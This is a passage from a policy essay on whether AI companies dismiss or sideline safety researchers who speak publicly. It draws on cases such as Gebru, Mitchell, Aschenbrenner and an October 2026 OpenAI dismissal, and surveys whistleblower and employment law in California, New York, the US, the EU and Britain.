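Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI also objected to some of his private conversations. He had told a think tank, and a friend in a direct message, that he expected AGI to become a government project, and OpenAI complained that he had "engaged on policy in a way they didn't like", according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner said that such conversations were normal at OpenAI, and several dozen former colleagues reportedly backed him up. He also had not signed the November 2023 staff letter demanding that Altman return as chief executive, which about 95 per cent of employees signed, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.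 Nobody has shown that this played any part in his dismissal, though it may have hurt his standing.

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team. In late 2020, managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper about the risks of large language models or take the Google authors' names off it. She replied with conditions and said she would arrange a date to leave if the company refused them. She also emailed an internal group to criticise Google's treatment of women and minorities. Google answered that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect and that parts of the email fell short of what it expected from a manager. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her.

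Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant work and that the authors had submitted it for review a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, responded that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The dispute was therefore about an internal complaint and a paper the company had not cleared. Gebru's paper criticized a technology Google sold, but it did so in a long argument with evidence rather than a passing remark.

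Google locked Mitchell out of her account in January 2021 and fired her in February. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, and had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had used automated scripts to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell, who had publicly criticised that treatment, said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity. Both accounts may be accurate, because documenting a complaint against an employer often requires collecting the employer's records, which can itself break a rule.

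OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, after she warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users and that its safeguards against child exploitation were too weak, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026). Demand Progress, an advocacy group that wanted stricter laws, left the company's side out of this press release. The Journal also reported that OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Neither side's account involves leaks, and her warnings were internal, so this was not a dispute about public speech.

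### Telling a pretext from a real breach

An employee may have broken a rule and still have been fired for dissent. Most people who work with sensitive information for years will break some rule, and a company that searches an outspoken employee's phone may well find a violation. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the company would have fired a quiet employee who had done the same thing. Courts have their own tests for this, but an outsider can learn something from when the dismissal happened, how detailed the company's reasons are, how it treated colleagues and whether its account stayed consistent.

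A dismissal soon after someone speaks out is suspicious, but less so if the person speaks out often, because any dismissal would then follow something they said. In the October case, the leak inquiry is the more obvious trigger. It began after The Information's story and ended in dismissals within weeks, while "Pacing the Frontier" had been public since July. But the leak concerned the subject the three had been campaigning on, so any inquiry into it would probably have included them whether or not they had done anything wrong. It is also odd that accusations about METR, outside safety groups and an executive's inbox all led to dismissals at the same hour. One investigation might have found several unrelated breaches, or the company might have decided whom to dismiss before it had found the reasons.

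Specific reasons are easier to check than vague ones. Google accused Mitchell of moving particular kinds of material, which other people could in principle verify. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI showed him the line it objected to, which let outsiders judge whether it justified dismissing him. The three researchers say they have never received a written explanation. OpenAI's wish to keep employment matters private is a decent reason for not telling the press, and details about a leak might reveal more of the secret, but neither explains why it could not give Korbak a written account of what he had done. His version of that meeting is the only public one, though, and OpenAI has not confirmed or denied it.

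The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated colleagues who did the same things. If it fired Balesni and Korbak partly for using Signal, other employees who discuss work there with messages set to disappear should have faced some discipline too. Korbak says the practice is common, but nobody has published figures for OpenAI. Managers might also worry more about disappearing messages sent to a suspected leaker than about those in routine chats. The company could show that it treated employees consistently by saying how many people it questioned in the inquiry and what penalties it imposed, without naming anyone.

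The 394 OpenAI employees who signed the petition for a slowdown are a large comparison group for dismissals over speech. There are no reports of a wider purge among them, so it is unlikely that anyone was fired for signing alone. The company could still have tolerated hundreds of signatures but lost patience with a few people who kept pressing the issue. It could also have fired only a few people to frighten the rest.

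Le Roux complained that Google had treated Gebru's paper differently from others, which is stronger evidence than anything Gebru could say about Google's motives. Google's explanation would look ordinary if reviewers had rejected many papers for a thin literature review, but if hers was nearly the only one, somebody had another reason for choosing it.

Companies also damage their case when their explanations change. OpenAI has consistently said that the three mishandled sensitive information and were not dismissed for their opinions, but the details are harder to reconcile. The first reports, based on unnamed sources, concerned information given to an outside safety group. Forlini noted that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to the researchers' communication with METR, the only reason Korbak says he was given. The company later said that Signal was not approved but was not the sole reason,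 and that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself a problem. This record is consistent with a company truthfully releasing a complicated story in pieces under legal advice, but also with one that decided on the dismissals before the reasons.

The researchers' accounts differ too. Korbak thinks OpenAI fired him over his warnings about monitoring. Chan reported that Balesni believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Wang described the message to remaining staff as a warning against raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups. Their explanations overlap, but all three are guessing at someone else's motives, and people who have just lost a job they cared about have reasons to prefer a flattering explanation.

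The researchers' best evidence is that the reasons given for their dismissal were vague. OpenAI's best evidence is that it had long tolerated their criticism, including Korbak's public complaint about the company. Neither is enough to decide the matter, and both would count for less if OpenAI answered the House Democrats' questions in detail. It doesn't have to, because individual members of Congress can't compel a company to answer a letter. A lawsuit can force a company to produce the emails behind a decision, which is one reason to follow Devin Kim's 2026 suit against xAI.

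### No known dismissal for a brief statement alone

None of these companies is known to have dismissed someone only for briefly stating that AI development should slow or stop. Gebru's dispute began with a research paper, Beiermeister's warnings were internal, and Google accused Mitchell of taking documents. In their public explanations of the October case, the three cited their work on monitoring and their contact with outside groups, and none of them blamed a particular post.

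Aschenbrenner's dismissal comes closest, because he says OpenAI held against him a few policy remarks that contained no company secrets. But he made the remarks privately, and they were a forecast about governments, not a call to stop. By his own account, they were also not the main reason he was dismissed. Benjamin De Kraker's dispute with xAI was over a single public post, but the post was about the quality of AI models, and he resigned before the company could carry out its threat to dismiss him.

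A dismissal of this kind could have happened without becoming public. A company that fired someone over a public statement would have good reason to record a different cause, and a junior employee might prefer to look for a new job quietly. Few employees have made such statements under their own names, so few could have been dismissed for them.

Some evidence suggests that people who make these statements can keep their jobs. Leo Gao was still at OpenAI ten months after his comment under the September 2025 post, and by then he was speaking more strongly. In the 2025 discussion, Soares said that "Evan" at Anthropic, presumably Evan Hubinger, could apparently talk this way and keep his job. Hubinger was still there a year later, when he publicly confirmed parts of Jacob Coxon's warning. But Gao and Hubinger are both well established and made these remarks on a forum or on social media, so their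 experience is poor evidence of what would happen to a junior researcher who said the same thing in an approved interview. On Nanda's account, that researcher would first lose permission for the next interview, not the job.

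## Sidelining without dismissal

An employer can sideline a researcher without dismissing them, for example by withdrawing permission to give interviews because of one remark. Soares told Nanda it would be "real sketchy" to fire someone over a friendly aside, and that he felt much the same if the aside got the researcher "sidelined or disempowered inside the company".

Companies have a practical reason to sideline researchers rather than dismiss them. Wiblin thinks companies fear that their own staff will turn against them, and a dismissal gives the remaining staff something definite to be angry about. Hardly anyone notices when a researcher is no longer invited to a meeting. Sidelining is therefore probably more common than dismissal, though nobody has counted cases of either.

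### What counts as sidelining

A researcher has been sidelined if they keep their job but lose duties, access to information, permission to speak or publish, or career prospects because of what someone said. Legal definitions of retaliation are narrower, so a company can often sideline a researcher without breaking the law.

The cause is the hardest condition to establish, because AI companies often reorganise. Transformer reported that Google DeepMind was effectively pulling back from some of its work in mechanistic interpretability, Nanda's field. A researcher who lost an interpretability project at that point would probably have lost it even if they had never commented on the AI race.

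After resigning from OpenAI in May 2024, Jan Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute, the processing power that experiments need, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). The shortage was a real loss, but it has no clear link to anything the team said. Leike published his criticism after leaving, so it can't have caused the shortage. Managers might have been punishing the team for arguments inside the company, though Leike did not claim this. They might also have simply given the chips to teams with products to release.

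A company may also restrict a researcher's work because it has justifiably lost trust in them. If a researcher sends a journalist unreleased test results, the company can reasonably respond to the leak by removing the researcher's access to the testing system. If it also blocks the researcher's unrelated papers for two years, it has gone well beyond protecting its secrets, and colleagues may fairly suspect that it is punishing an opinion.

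Colleagues' disapproval becomes sidelining only when it affects the researcher's work, for instance if a manager acts on it or nobody will run experiments with the researcher any more. The friend in Buteau's reconstructed dialogue worried about "how much face I'd lose with my colleagues" by calling for an international agreement. Losing face is unpleasant, but colleagues are entitled to think that someone's podcast appearance was foolish.

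General restrictions on speech also fall outside the definition. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, November 2026) reported growing frustration among Google DeepMind employees in London with legally binding limits on what they may say. Such limits may do more to keep the public uninformed than any individual penalty, but they apply to people who have never said anything controversial, and nobody has lost anything because of a remark.

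### How a researcher can lose influence

Losing permission to speak to the media is the mildest form of sidelining, and the easiest to recognise because the press office has to refuse a particular request. Blocked publication is harder to recognise because every author has papers delayed or rejected. A rejection counts as sidelining only if reviewers would have approved the same paper from a colleague who criticised the industry less in public.

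A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that most comments from reviewers outside the research team were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right. He said this affected which projects people took on, because few wanted to put a lot of time into work they might not be able to publish. A former researcher there, possibly the same person, said the bar was "much, much lower" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If so, the reviewers were biased against a subject, which affected everyone who studied it, outspoken or not. But that bias would also make it easy to punish an outspoken author, because another rejected paper about risks would not seem unusual.

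Excluding researchers from projects or information does more direct damage to safety work, because they can't test a model they can't access. It is also easy to defend, since AI companies restrict their most sensitive projects to people who need to know about them. A manager can leave a researcher off the list without giving a reason, and the researcher may never find out what is happening in the project.

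A stalled promotion takes longer to notice. It costs the researcher money and can keep them out of the meetings where senior staff decide whether a model is safe to release. Someone who joined the company to influence those decisions may care more about being left out of them than about the lost pay.

Public criticism can also reduce the influence of researchers who did not speak out. Nanda worried that it would make senior managers think less of safety researchers as a group. Suppose one member of a team makes headlines by calling the AI race insane. A month later, a colleague asks for two more weeks to test a model, and an executive who is still irritated says no. The colleague never criticised anyone and may not learn why the request failed. Such a penalty also gives the team a reason to ask its most outspoken member to be quiet, without the executive having to ask.

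An outspoken researcher probably also has fewer possible employers, but may be more attractive to some of them. The former employee who described OpenAI's reviews asked Transformer not to name him because he feared professional retaliation, even though he had already left the company. But according to the Wall Street Journal's report in Hindustan Times, METR has hired Ryan Greenblatt, who had publicly urged an investigation of the Hugging Face attack and whom OpenAI's investigators named as a suspected leaker. Greenblatt wasn't an AI company employee when he called for the investigation, and METR is a non-profit that may value what a company would dislike.

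### The dispute over media permission

Nanda and Soares agree that a company might stop a researcher's interviews after a brief statement, but they disagree about how much this matters. Nanda said he was asking whether it was "a reasonable way for a company to act", not whether the overall effect would be to mislead the world. He has a fairly good case on the first question, because companies have ordinary reasons to limit interviews. He also pointed out that only a small fraction of safety researchers do media work, and that it accounts for a small part of his own impact. Someone who joined a company because they expected to make AI safer there should not change their mind on learning that it "does a normal company thing".

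Soares worried more about the audience. He called the practice "alignmentwashing" and said working for such a company was probably substantially worse than the researcher's next best opportunity. He also doubted that a company that stopped people from publicly acknowledging well-known dangers would listen to them in private.

Suppose ten researchers at a company regularly appear on podcasts, and four of them think the AI race is reckless. Each of the four says so once and loses permission to appear. From then on, the public hears only from the other six, and will reasonably conclude that the company's researchers are fairly relaxed about the race. The public can therefore be badly misinformed even though nobody has lied and each of the four has lost only a small part of their work.

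Nanda partly accepted this. He said he felt "kinda sad" that people who watched his interview with 80,000 Hours might draw incorrect inferences if they assumed he was fully speaking his mind. He thought this was a real downside, but one worth accepting. His advice that listeners should allow for an employee's caution doesn't help them much, though, because they can't tell how much a guest is holding back, if anything.

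Withdrawing permission meets all the conditions for sidelining, but how serious it is depends a lot on how far the company goes. Nanda can fairly call it normal for a company to turn down one general interview or ask for a disclaimer next time. An indefinite ban that also covers technical talks is much worse, because other scientists learn from those talks who did the work. Losing them over one sentence would be out of proportion to any embarrassment the sentence caused.

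### What researchers say about the internal costs

Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind before OpenAI, made the argument in the previous year's discussion that reputational risk works by herd mentality. According to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, he had been at OpenAI since 2021 and resigned because it had become harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world. Ngo later said he had felt "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking in public at OpenAI, and had felt it less strongly at DeepMind.

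Ngo also said that, in hindsight, he often had no good reason to fear concrete consequences. For a while he was roughly indifferent about leaving OpenAI, yet he was still scared of making people angry enough to fire him. His account doesn't show that OpenAI penalised anybody, and he has said elsewhere that distrust of the company's leaders was a significant reason he left, which may affect how he remembers his time there. But if someone who hardly minded losing his job was afraid to speak, a promise not to fire people will do little to reassure them.

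The Anthropic employee who spoke in favour of a worldwide moratorium inside the company had a much easier time, with few repercussions. But that employee doesn't work on safety, so managers could hardly dismiss the remarks as the safety team's usual complaints. The employee was also comfortable enough to write about the experience publicly, which someone who had lost a project after saying the same thing would have been less likely to do.

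Nanda thought that if he publicly called for a ban, the call would either go unnoticed and achieve nothing, or get noticed and reduce his influence, because people inside the company would be annoyed about the potential trouble. A participant asked him how probable it was that managers would think worse of safety researchers, and whether anyone would be able to see it happen. Nanda gave no figure because he regarded it as a matter of degree. He meant that executives would prefer employees not to speak this way, "even if it won't actually stop them", and was not predicting significant retaliation.

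Nanda does not mention a third possible outcome, in which a legislator's adviser reads such a statement and takes it seriously without anyone at the company hearing about it. This is less likely for Nanda, who is well known, than for most members of his team.

Ishual and Bagiński asked companies to let employees speak "without any official retaliation". One respondent expected little conflict over this, because he didn't expect official retaliation for statements like Leo Gao's. He may be right, but most of what worried Nanda and Ngo would not be official. For example, an executive who stops returning someone's messages hasn't made an official decision that the company could promise to reverse.

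### The chilling effect

In August 2024, a few months after he left OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo said there had been a "chilling effect" on people there who were trying to publish research on the risks of AGI, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. He said the communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what was appropriate to publish. He also estimated that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained, and thought those who left had been "individually giving up" rather than coordinating their departures. People who leave can speak more freely, but the critics who stay are easier to pick out because the group is smaller.

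The dismissals of October 2026 gave OpenAI's employees a more recent reason to worry. In their letter, reported in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to "speak and operate" in ways that had been integral to working there until the week before. They blamed the company's internal and external communications about the firings. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. In her post, which The Indian Express quotes, Wang warned the people still at OpenAI that "you could be next, without being told why".

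Wang's last few words explain how a dismissal can frighten people who have done nothing similar. If OpenAI had told its staff that somebody sent a particular design document to an outsider, they would know not to send design documents. They can't tell from a general accusation of mishandling sensitive information what is forbidden, so a cautious employee may stop talking to METR altogether. The company could have had a good reason to dismiss all three and still have caused this fear by explaining itself so vaguely.

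It is much harder to say how widespread the fear is. Korbak was passing on what unnamed colleagues had told him, and people who contact a friend after a dismissal are likely to be the most upset. He also thinks the dismissal was unjust, which gives him a reason to emphasise its effects. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi predicted that "speech will be chilled" and noted that people at OpenAI had not commented. They may have been afraid, but they may also have believed the company or thought they knew too little to say anything useful.

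A chilling effect also makes sidelining harder to find. If a company has sidelined no outspoken researchers in the past year, it may tolerate criticism, or its researchers may have been too frightened to speak out.

### Research on silence at work

Employees in other industries often stay silent too, usually for less dramatic reasons than fear of dismissal. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees in several industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and 85 per cent had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason these employees gave was fear that others would see them negatively. The sample is small, but this reason fits the worries about "vibes" and lost face that Buteau's friends described.

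In *Why Employees Are Afraid to Speak*, Detert and Edmondson (2007) described interviews with nearly 200 people at a large high-technology company. The company had plenty of formal ways to raise concerns, yet about half of those interviewed did not feel safe speaking up. Some repeated stories about colleagues who had said something in public and then suddenly disappeared from the company. Such stories may be false or leave out the real reason for a departure, but employees who believe them will still be careful.

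Canadian government scientists are a closer comparison, because they needed permission to talk to journalists about their own research. In 2013 their union, the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, published *The Big Chill*, based on a survey that 4,069 scientists completed, about a quarter of those invited. The union was campaigning against the restrictions, and scientists who resented them were probably more likely to reply. Ninety per cent felt they could not speak freely to the media about their work, but only 37 per cent said managers or public relations staff had prevented them from answering a question from the public or the media in the previous five years.

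A new government relaxed the rules in late 2015. When the union repeated the survey in 2017, 53 per cent still felt that they could not speak freely. This was a large improvement, which suggests that permission rules matter a good deal, but also that many people remain cautious after the rules change. If an AI company told its researchers that they could say what they liked about a pause, some would probably doubt it.

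Figures on actual penalties are less consistent. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects federal employees from improper treatment, surveyed about 42,000 of them in 2010. About a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report of wrongdoing said they had experienced reprisals or threats of reprisals. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a non-profit that surveys private and public employees, put the retaliation rate among Americans who reported misconduct at 44 per cent in 2017 and 79 per cent in 2020. Retaliation is unlikely to have increased that much in three years, so these percentages probably depend heavily on how a survey asks about it and who answers.

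*What Do Proactive People Do?* (Seibert, Kraimer and Crant, 2001) followed 180 employees over two years and found that those who spoke up more at work made slower progress in pay and promotions. Speaking up may have held them back, but they may also have spoken up more because their careers had stalled and they had more to complain about.

Nearly all of this research concerns complaints and suggestions inside an organisation, or reports of wrongdoing. A safety researcher who says that every company should stop is doing neither, and can usually find another job more easily than a federal clerk can. The studies are better evidence that fear and silence are common at work than of how often an AI company would punish a brief statement.

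### Two promotions out of twelve

A hypothetical example shows why the suspicions of one researcher, or even a dozen, can be so hard to confirm. Suppose a company promotes 30 per cent of its researchers each year, and 12 of them have said in public that AI development should slow down. If speaking out made no difference, between three and four of the 12 would get promotions in an average year. This year only two do, and the other ten suspect they were passed over because they spoke out.

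If each of the 12 independently has a 30 per cent chance, the probability of exactly *k* promotions is

C(12, *k*) × 0.3^*k* × 0.7^(12 − *k*),

where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* people from 12. This gives about 1.4 per cent for no promotions, 7.1 per cent for one and 16.8 per cent for two. Adding these together, chance alone would produce two or fewer promotions about 25 per cent of the time, or one year in four. The company could be completely fair and still get this result regularly.

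It is just as easy to miss real discrimination. Researchers often treat a result as notable if chance would produce one at least that extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. By that standard, only a year with no promotions among the 12 would count. But suppose the company was punishing them by halving each person's chance of promotion to 15 per cent. All 12 would miss out in only about 14 per cent of years, so an observer who waited for that result would overlook severe discrimination roughly six years out of seven.

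The test works much better with larger groups. At the same annual promotion rate, OpenAI would promote about 118 of the 394 employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier". By chance, it would promote 100 or fewer about 3 per cent of the time. But OpenAI endorsed that letter, so fair treatment of its signatories would be weak evidence of how the company treats someone who asks for a halt.

Even a clear gap in promotions between outspoken researchers and their colleagues could have causes other than sidelining. Outspoken researchers may be senior people with few promotions left to get, or they may have spent time on public advocacy that their colleagues spent on papers. It would help to compare them with colleagues of the same grade, on the same teams, who had similar performance ratings before anyone spoke publicly. The promotion committee's notes would help even more, particularly if they showed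 that someone had brought up a researcher's public comments.

Press office records could reveal more with fewer people, because they can be used to compare the same researcher before and after a remark. Suppose the office approved nine of a researcher's ten interview requests before the remark and one of ten afterwards. If those ten approvals had fallen at random among the 20 requests, a drop that large would happen about once in 1,800 times. The later requests might have come from more hostile programmes, so the office's written reasons would matter too. Similar comparisons could use the dates when a researcher gained and lost access to projects, and the time reviewers took over each paper.

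The company holds nearly all of these records. A researcher can keep dated notes of requests and refusals, but copying internal files to prove a grievance is risky, as Margaret Mitchell's dismissal from Google suggests. A company that wanted to reassure its staff could let an outside auditor compare the records and publish totals without names. It could also survey researchers anonymously every year on whether they feel free to say that development should slow down, because promotion records can't show whether people are keeping quiet.

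## What employment and whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower statutes mostly protect people who give a particular kind of information to a particular recipient. A safety researcher who tells California's attorney general that an unreleased model could help someone make a nerve agent has fairly good protection. If the same researcher tells a podcast audience that every AI company should stop, those statutes almost certainly don't apply, because the audience is not a listed recipient and the remark discloses nothing. The researcher must then rely on laws about political activity, collective action or belief, which legislators wrote for other disputes. Some of these laws may well cover a call for a halt, but courts have hardly begun to apply them to AI researchers.

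### California's whistleblower statutes

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. An employer may not retaliate against someone who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee is protected even if they were wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe the law was violated. Safety researchers may find this protection hard to use because building a dangerous AI model is mostly legal. Devin Kim's suit against xAI, as Insurance Journal reported, tries to overcome this problem by arguing that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" that the company would commit unlawful acts.

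SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, partly fills the gap by letting some employees report a danger even if nobody has broken a law. The danger must be specific and substantial and result from a "catastrophic risk". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

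Only "covered employees" get this extra protection, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but that a court could limit the term to people who work on catastrophic risks. An interpretability researcher who never tests models for release therefore can't be sure of qualifying. Contractors don't qualify, as lawmakers removed them from the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing who could use the law.

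The employer must be a "frontier developer", meaning it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI. That count is old, but an employee may still have to find out how much computing power their company used to know whether the law covers them.

The text at FindLaw lists the permitted recipients: the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside safety groups are not on the list. SB 53 therefore probably would not protect Tomek Korbak's messages to METR's investigator, but it could protect warnings he gave his managers if the danger they described was serious enough.

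Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Employees may use it in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" to believe what they report. LawAI points out that an employee could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under the section if the company punished them. The state can fine an employer only $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a company that size, so a lawsuit by the employee is the more serious deterrent.

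### Political activity in California and New York

Two older California statutes may protect the test sentence. Section 1101 of the Labor Code bars employers from adopting rules that prevent employees from taking part in politics or that tend to control their political activities. Section 1102 bars employers from using the threat of dismissal to make employees follow or avoid a course of political action. Neither section limits its protection to employees who disclose wrongdoing or report to an official recipient.

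"Politics" here covers more than elections. In *Mallard v. Boring* (1960), a California appeal court described political activity as "the espousal of a candidate or a cause", plus some action to get others to accept it. The state's Supreme Court used this description in *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979) to hold that campaigning for gay rights was political activity. Campaigning for a law against building superintelligence would seem to qualify as easily.

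A brief statement is a harder case. "I would rather every company stopped" expresses a preference without asking the audience to support a law or do anything else, so a court could treat it as an ordinary opinion about an industry. Adding "and Congress should require it" would strengthen the legal argument for protecting the remark, though the employer would probably like it less. Repetition could also help the researcher, since regular remarks make it easier to show that someone is promoting a cause.

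*Ali v. L.A. Focus Publication* (2003) is probably the closest California precedent to a dispute over a podcast. The appeal court accepted that a newspaper may control what it prints, but let an editor pursue his claim that the paper had fired him for criticising a congresswoman on a radio show. An employer can still win by showing that it objected to something other than politics. In *Couch v. Morgan Stanley* (2015), a financial adviser who won a seat on a county board lost his case because the firm objected to the conflict between the office and his job. An AI company would probably argue that it acted against a researcher because their campaign had made colleagues unwilling to share information with them, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

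New York's equivalent is much narrower. Section 201-d of its Labor Law protects political activities outside working hours and away from the employer's premises and equipment, but only running for office, campaigning for a candidate and raising funds for a candidate or party. It also protects lawful recreation, such as sports, hobbies and reading. Going on a podcast to call for an AI pause doesn't fit either category well, and the employer has a defence if the activity creates a material conflict with its business interests.

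New York offers better protection to people who have a specific danger to report. Since 2022, section 740 of the New York Labor Law has protected employees, former employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger doesn't have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. They may report it to a supervisor or a public body, including members of Congress and their staff, but they usually have to try to notify the employer before going to a public body. The state attorney general has invited AI workers to send confidential complaints through a secure portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*.

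### Acting together over working conditions

Section 7 of the US National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. The Act covers most private employers but excludes supervisors and managers, so a researcher who runs a team may have no claim. A single employee can qualify by speaking for colleagues or trying to start group action, but usually not by giving only a personal opinion.

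The group's aim also has to concern its members' interests as employees. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that employees can pursue those interests by appealing to legislators and the public, but that some causes are too remote from working life to be protected. A joint demand by researchers for clear rules about talking to METR, or for a promise that nobody will lose their job for discussing extinction, concerns their working conditions, but a joint call for the world to stop building AI mostly does not, even though a halt would certainly affect their jobs.

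Employees can lose the protection by being disloyal. In the *Jefferson Standard* case (1953), technicians at a television station handed out leaflets during a contract dispute, calling the station's programmes second-rate without mentioning the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissals because they had attacked the employer's product without connecting the criticism to their working conditions. A researcher who says "our models are unsafe" could lose protection for the same reason. A group that says "we want to be able to tell you our models are unsafe without being fired" has a better claim to protection, although its statement may embarrass the company just as much.

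### The Pickering test for public employees

The Pickering test, which weighs a government employee's speech against the agency's work, would suit the test sentence much better than any of these statutes. An Illinois school board dismissed Marvin Pickering, a teacher, for a letter to a local newspaper criticising how the board raised and spent money. The Supreme Court ruled for him, partly because he didn't work closely with the people he had criticised and the letter had not interfered with his teaching or the schools' operation.

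A court applying this to an AI company would ask whether the remark had disrupted the work. A friendly sentence on a podcast probably wouldn't have, but two hours of attacks on named colleagues might. However, the Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. A government scientist whose agency had arranged the podcast might therefore lose, while one who said the same thing on a personal account would have a good case.

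Section 31-51q of Connecticut's General Statutes gives employees of private companies similar protection. It covers constitutionally protected speech unless the speech substantially interferes with the employee's job performance or working relationship with the employer. Few of the best-known AI safety teams work in Connecticut, but the law shows that a legislature can protect private employees' speech in this way.

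### The federal bill

The United States has no general whistleblower statute for private-sector employees. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 protects people at listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. It might help a researcher who believed that the company had hidden a known danger from investors, but it does not cover reports of danger that involve no suspected fraud.

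Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security that a company has failed to deal with properly. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) prefer this standard to SB 53's because the employee would not have to predict more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The bill would also protect people who report security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal AI technology. It would stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. AIWI notes that successful employees could get double back pay.

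The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do little to protect brief public statements. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, explain that it covers reports to appropriate officials or inside the company, but not disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. They also expect that fears of "highly speculative future harms" would not qualify, and an employer would certainly argue that a forecast of human extinction is such a fear.

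The bill has support from both parties but has moved slowly. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* described as still under negotiation. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still listed the bill as pending on 5 November.

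Congress could also reduce the protection that California employees have. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that for three years, a House package would override state laws on how companies build AI models, and that California's frontier safety law is among those it would replace with federal rules. The package's June draft included its own whistleblower protections, according to Sayidali and colleagues, so the effect on employees would depend on the final wording.

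### Protected disclosures in Europe

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learned about through work. Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extends this protection to people who report breaches of that Act. The extension took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *Whistleblower & KI-Sicherheit*, an article in the German trade magazine digital-magazin.de. The protection covers employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, but independent researchers with no working relationship to the company do not get the employment protections.

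Unlike SB 53, the directive sometimes protects people who go to the press. Article 15 allows this if the person has already reported the breach to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action within the time limit, usually three months. It also allows immediate publication if the person reasonably believes the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. Human extinction would be irreversible, but the researcher still has to report a breach of EU law, and racing to build superintelligence is not automatically a breach.

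Britain has left the EU, so Google DeepMind's London staff rely on the Employment Rights Act 1996. It protects workers who make a disclosure that they reasonably believe is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. A disclosure that somebody's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered" can qualify even if nobody has broken a law.

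The worker has to disclose information. In *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that a statement needs enough factual content and detail to be capable of showing the danger. "I think this race is reckless" probably has too little. The word "likely" is another obstacle, because the Employment Appeal Tribunal interpreted it in *Kraus v Penna* (2004) as more probable than not. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent doesn't think extinction is likely in that sense. They can reply that only the danger has to be likely, and that a 10 per cent chance of death is already a danger. This seems right to me in ordinary English, but *Kraus* concerned a different part of the section and a tribunal might not agree.

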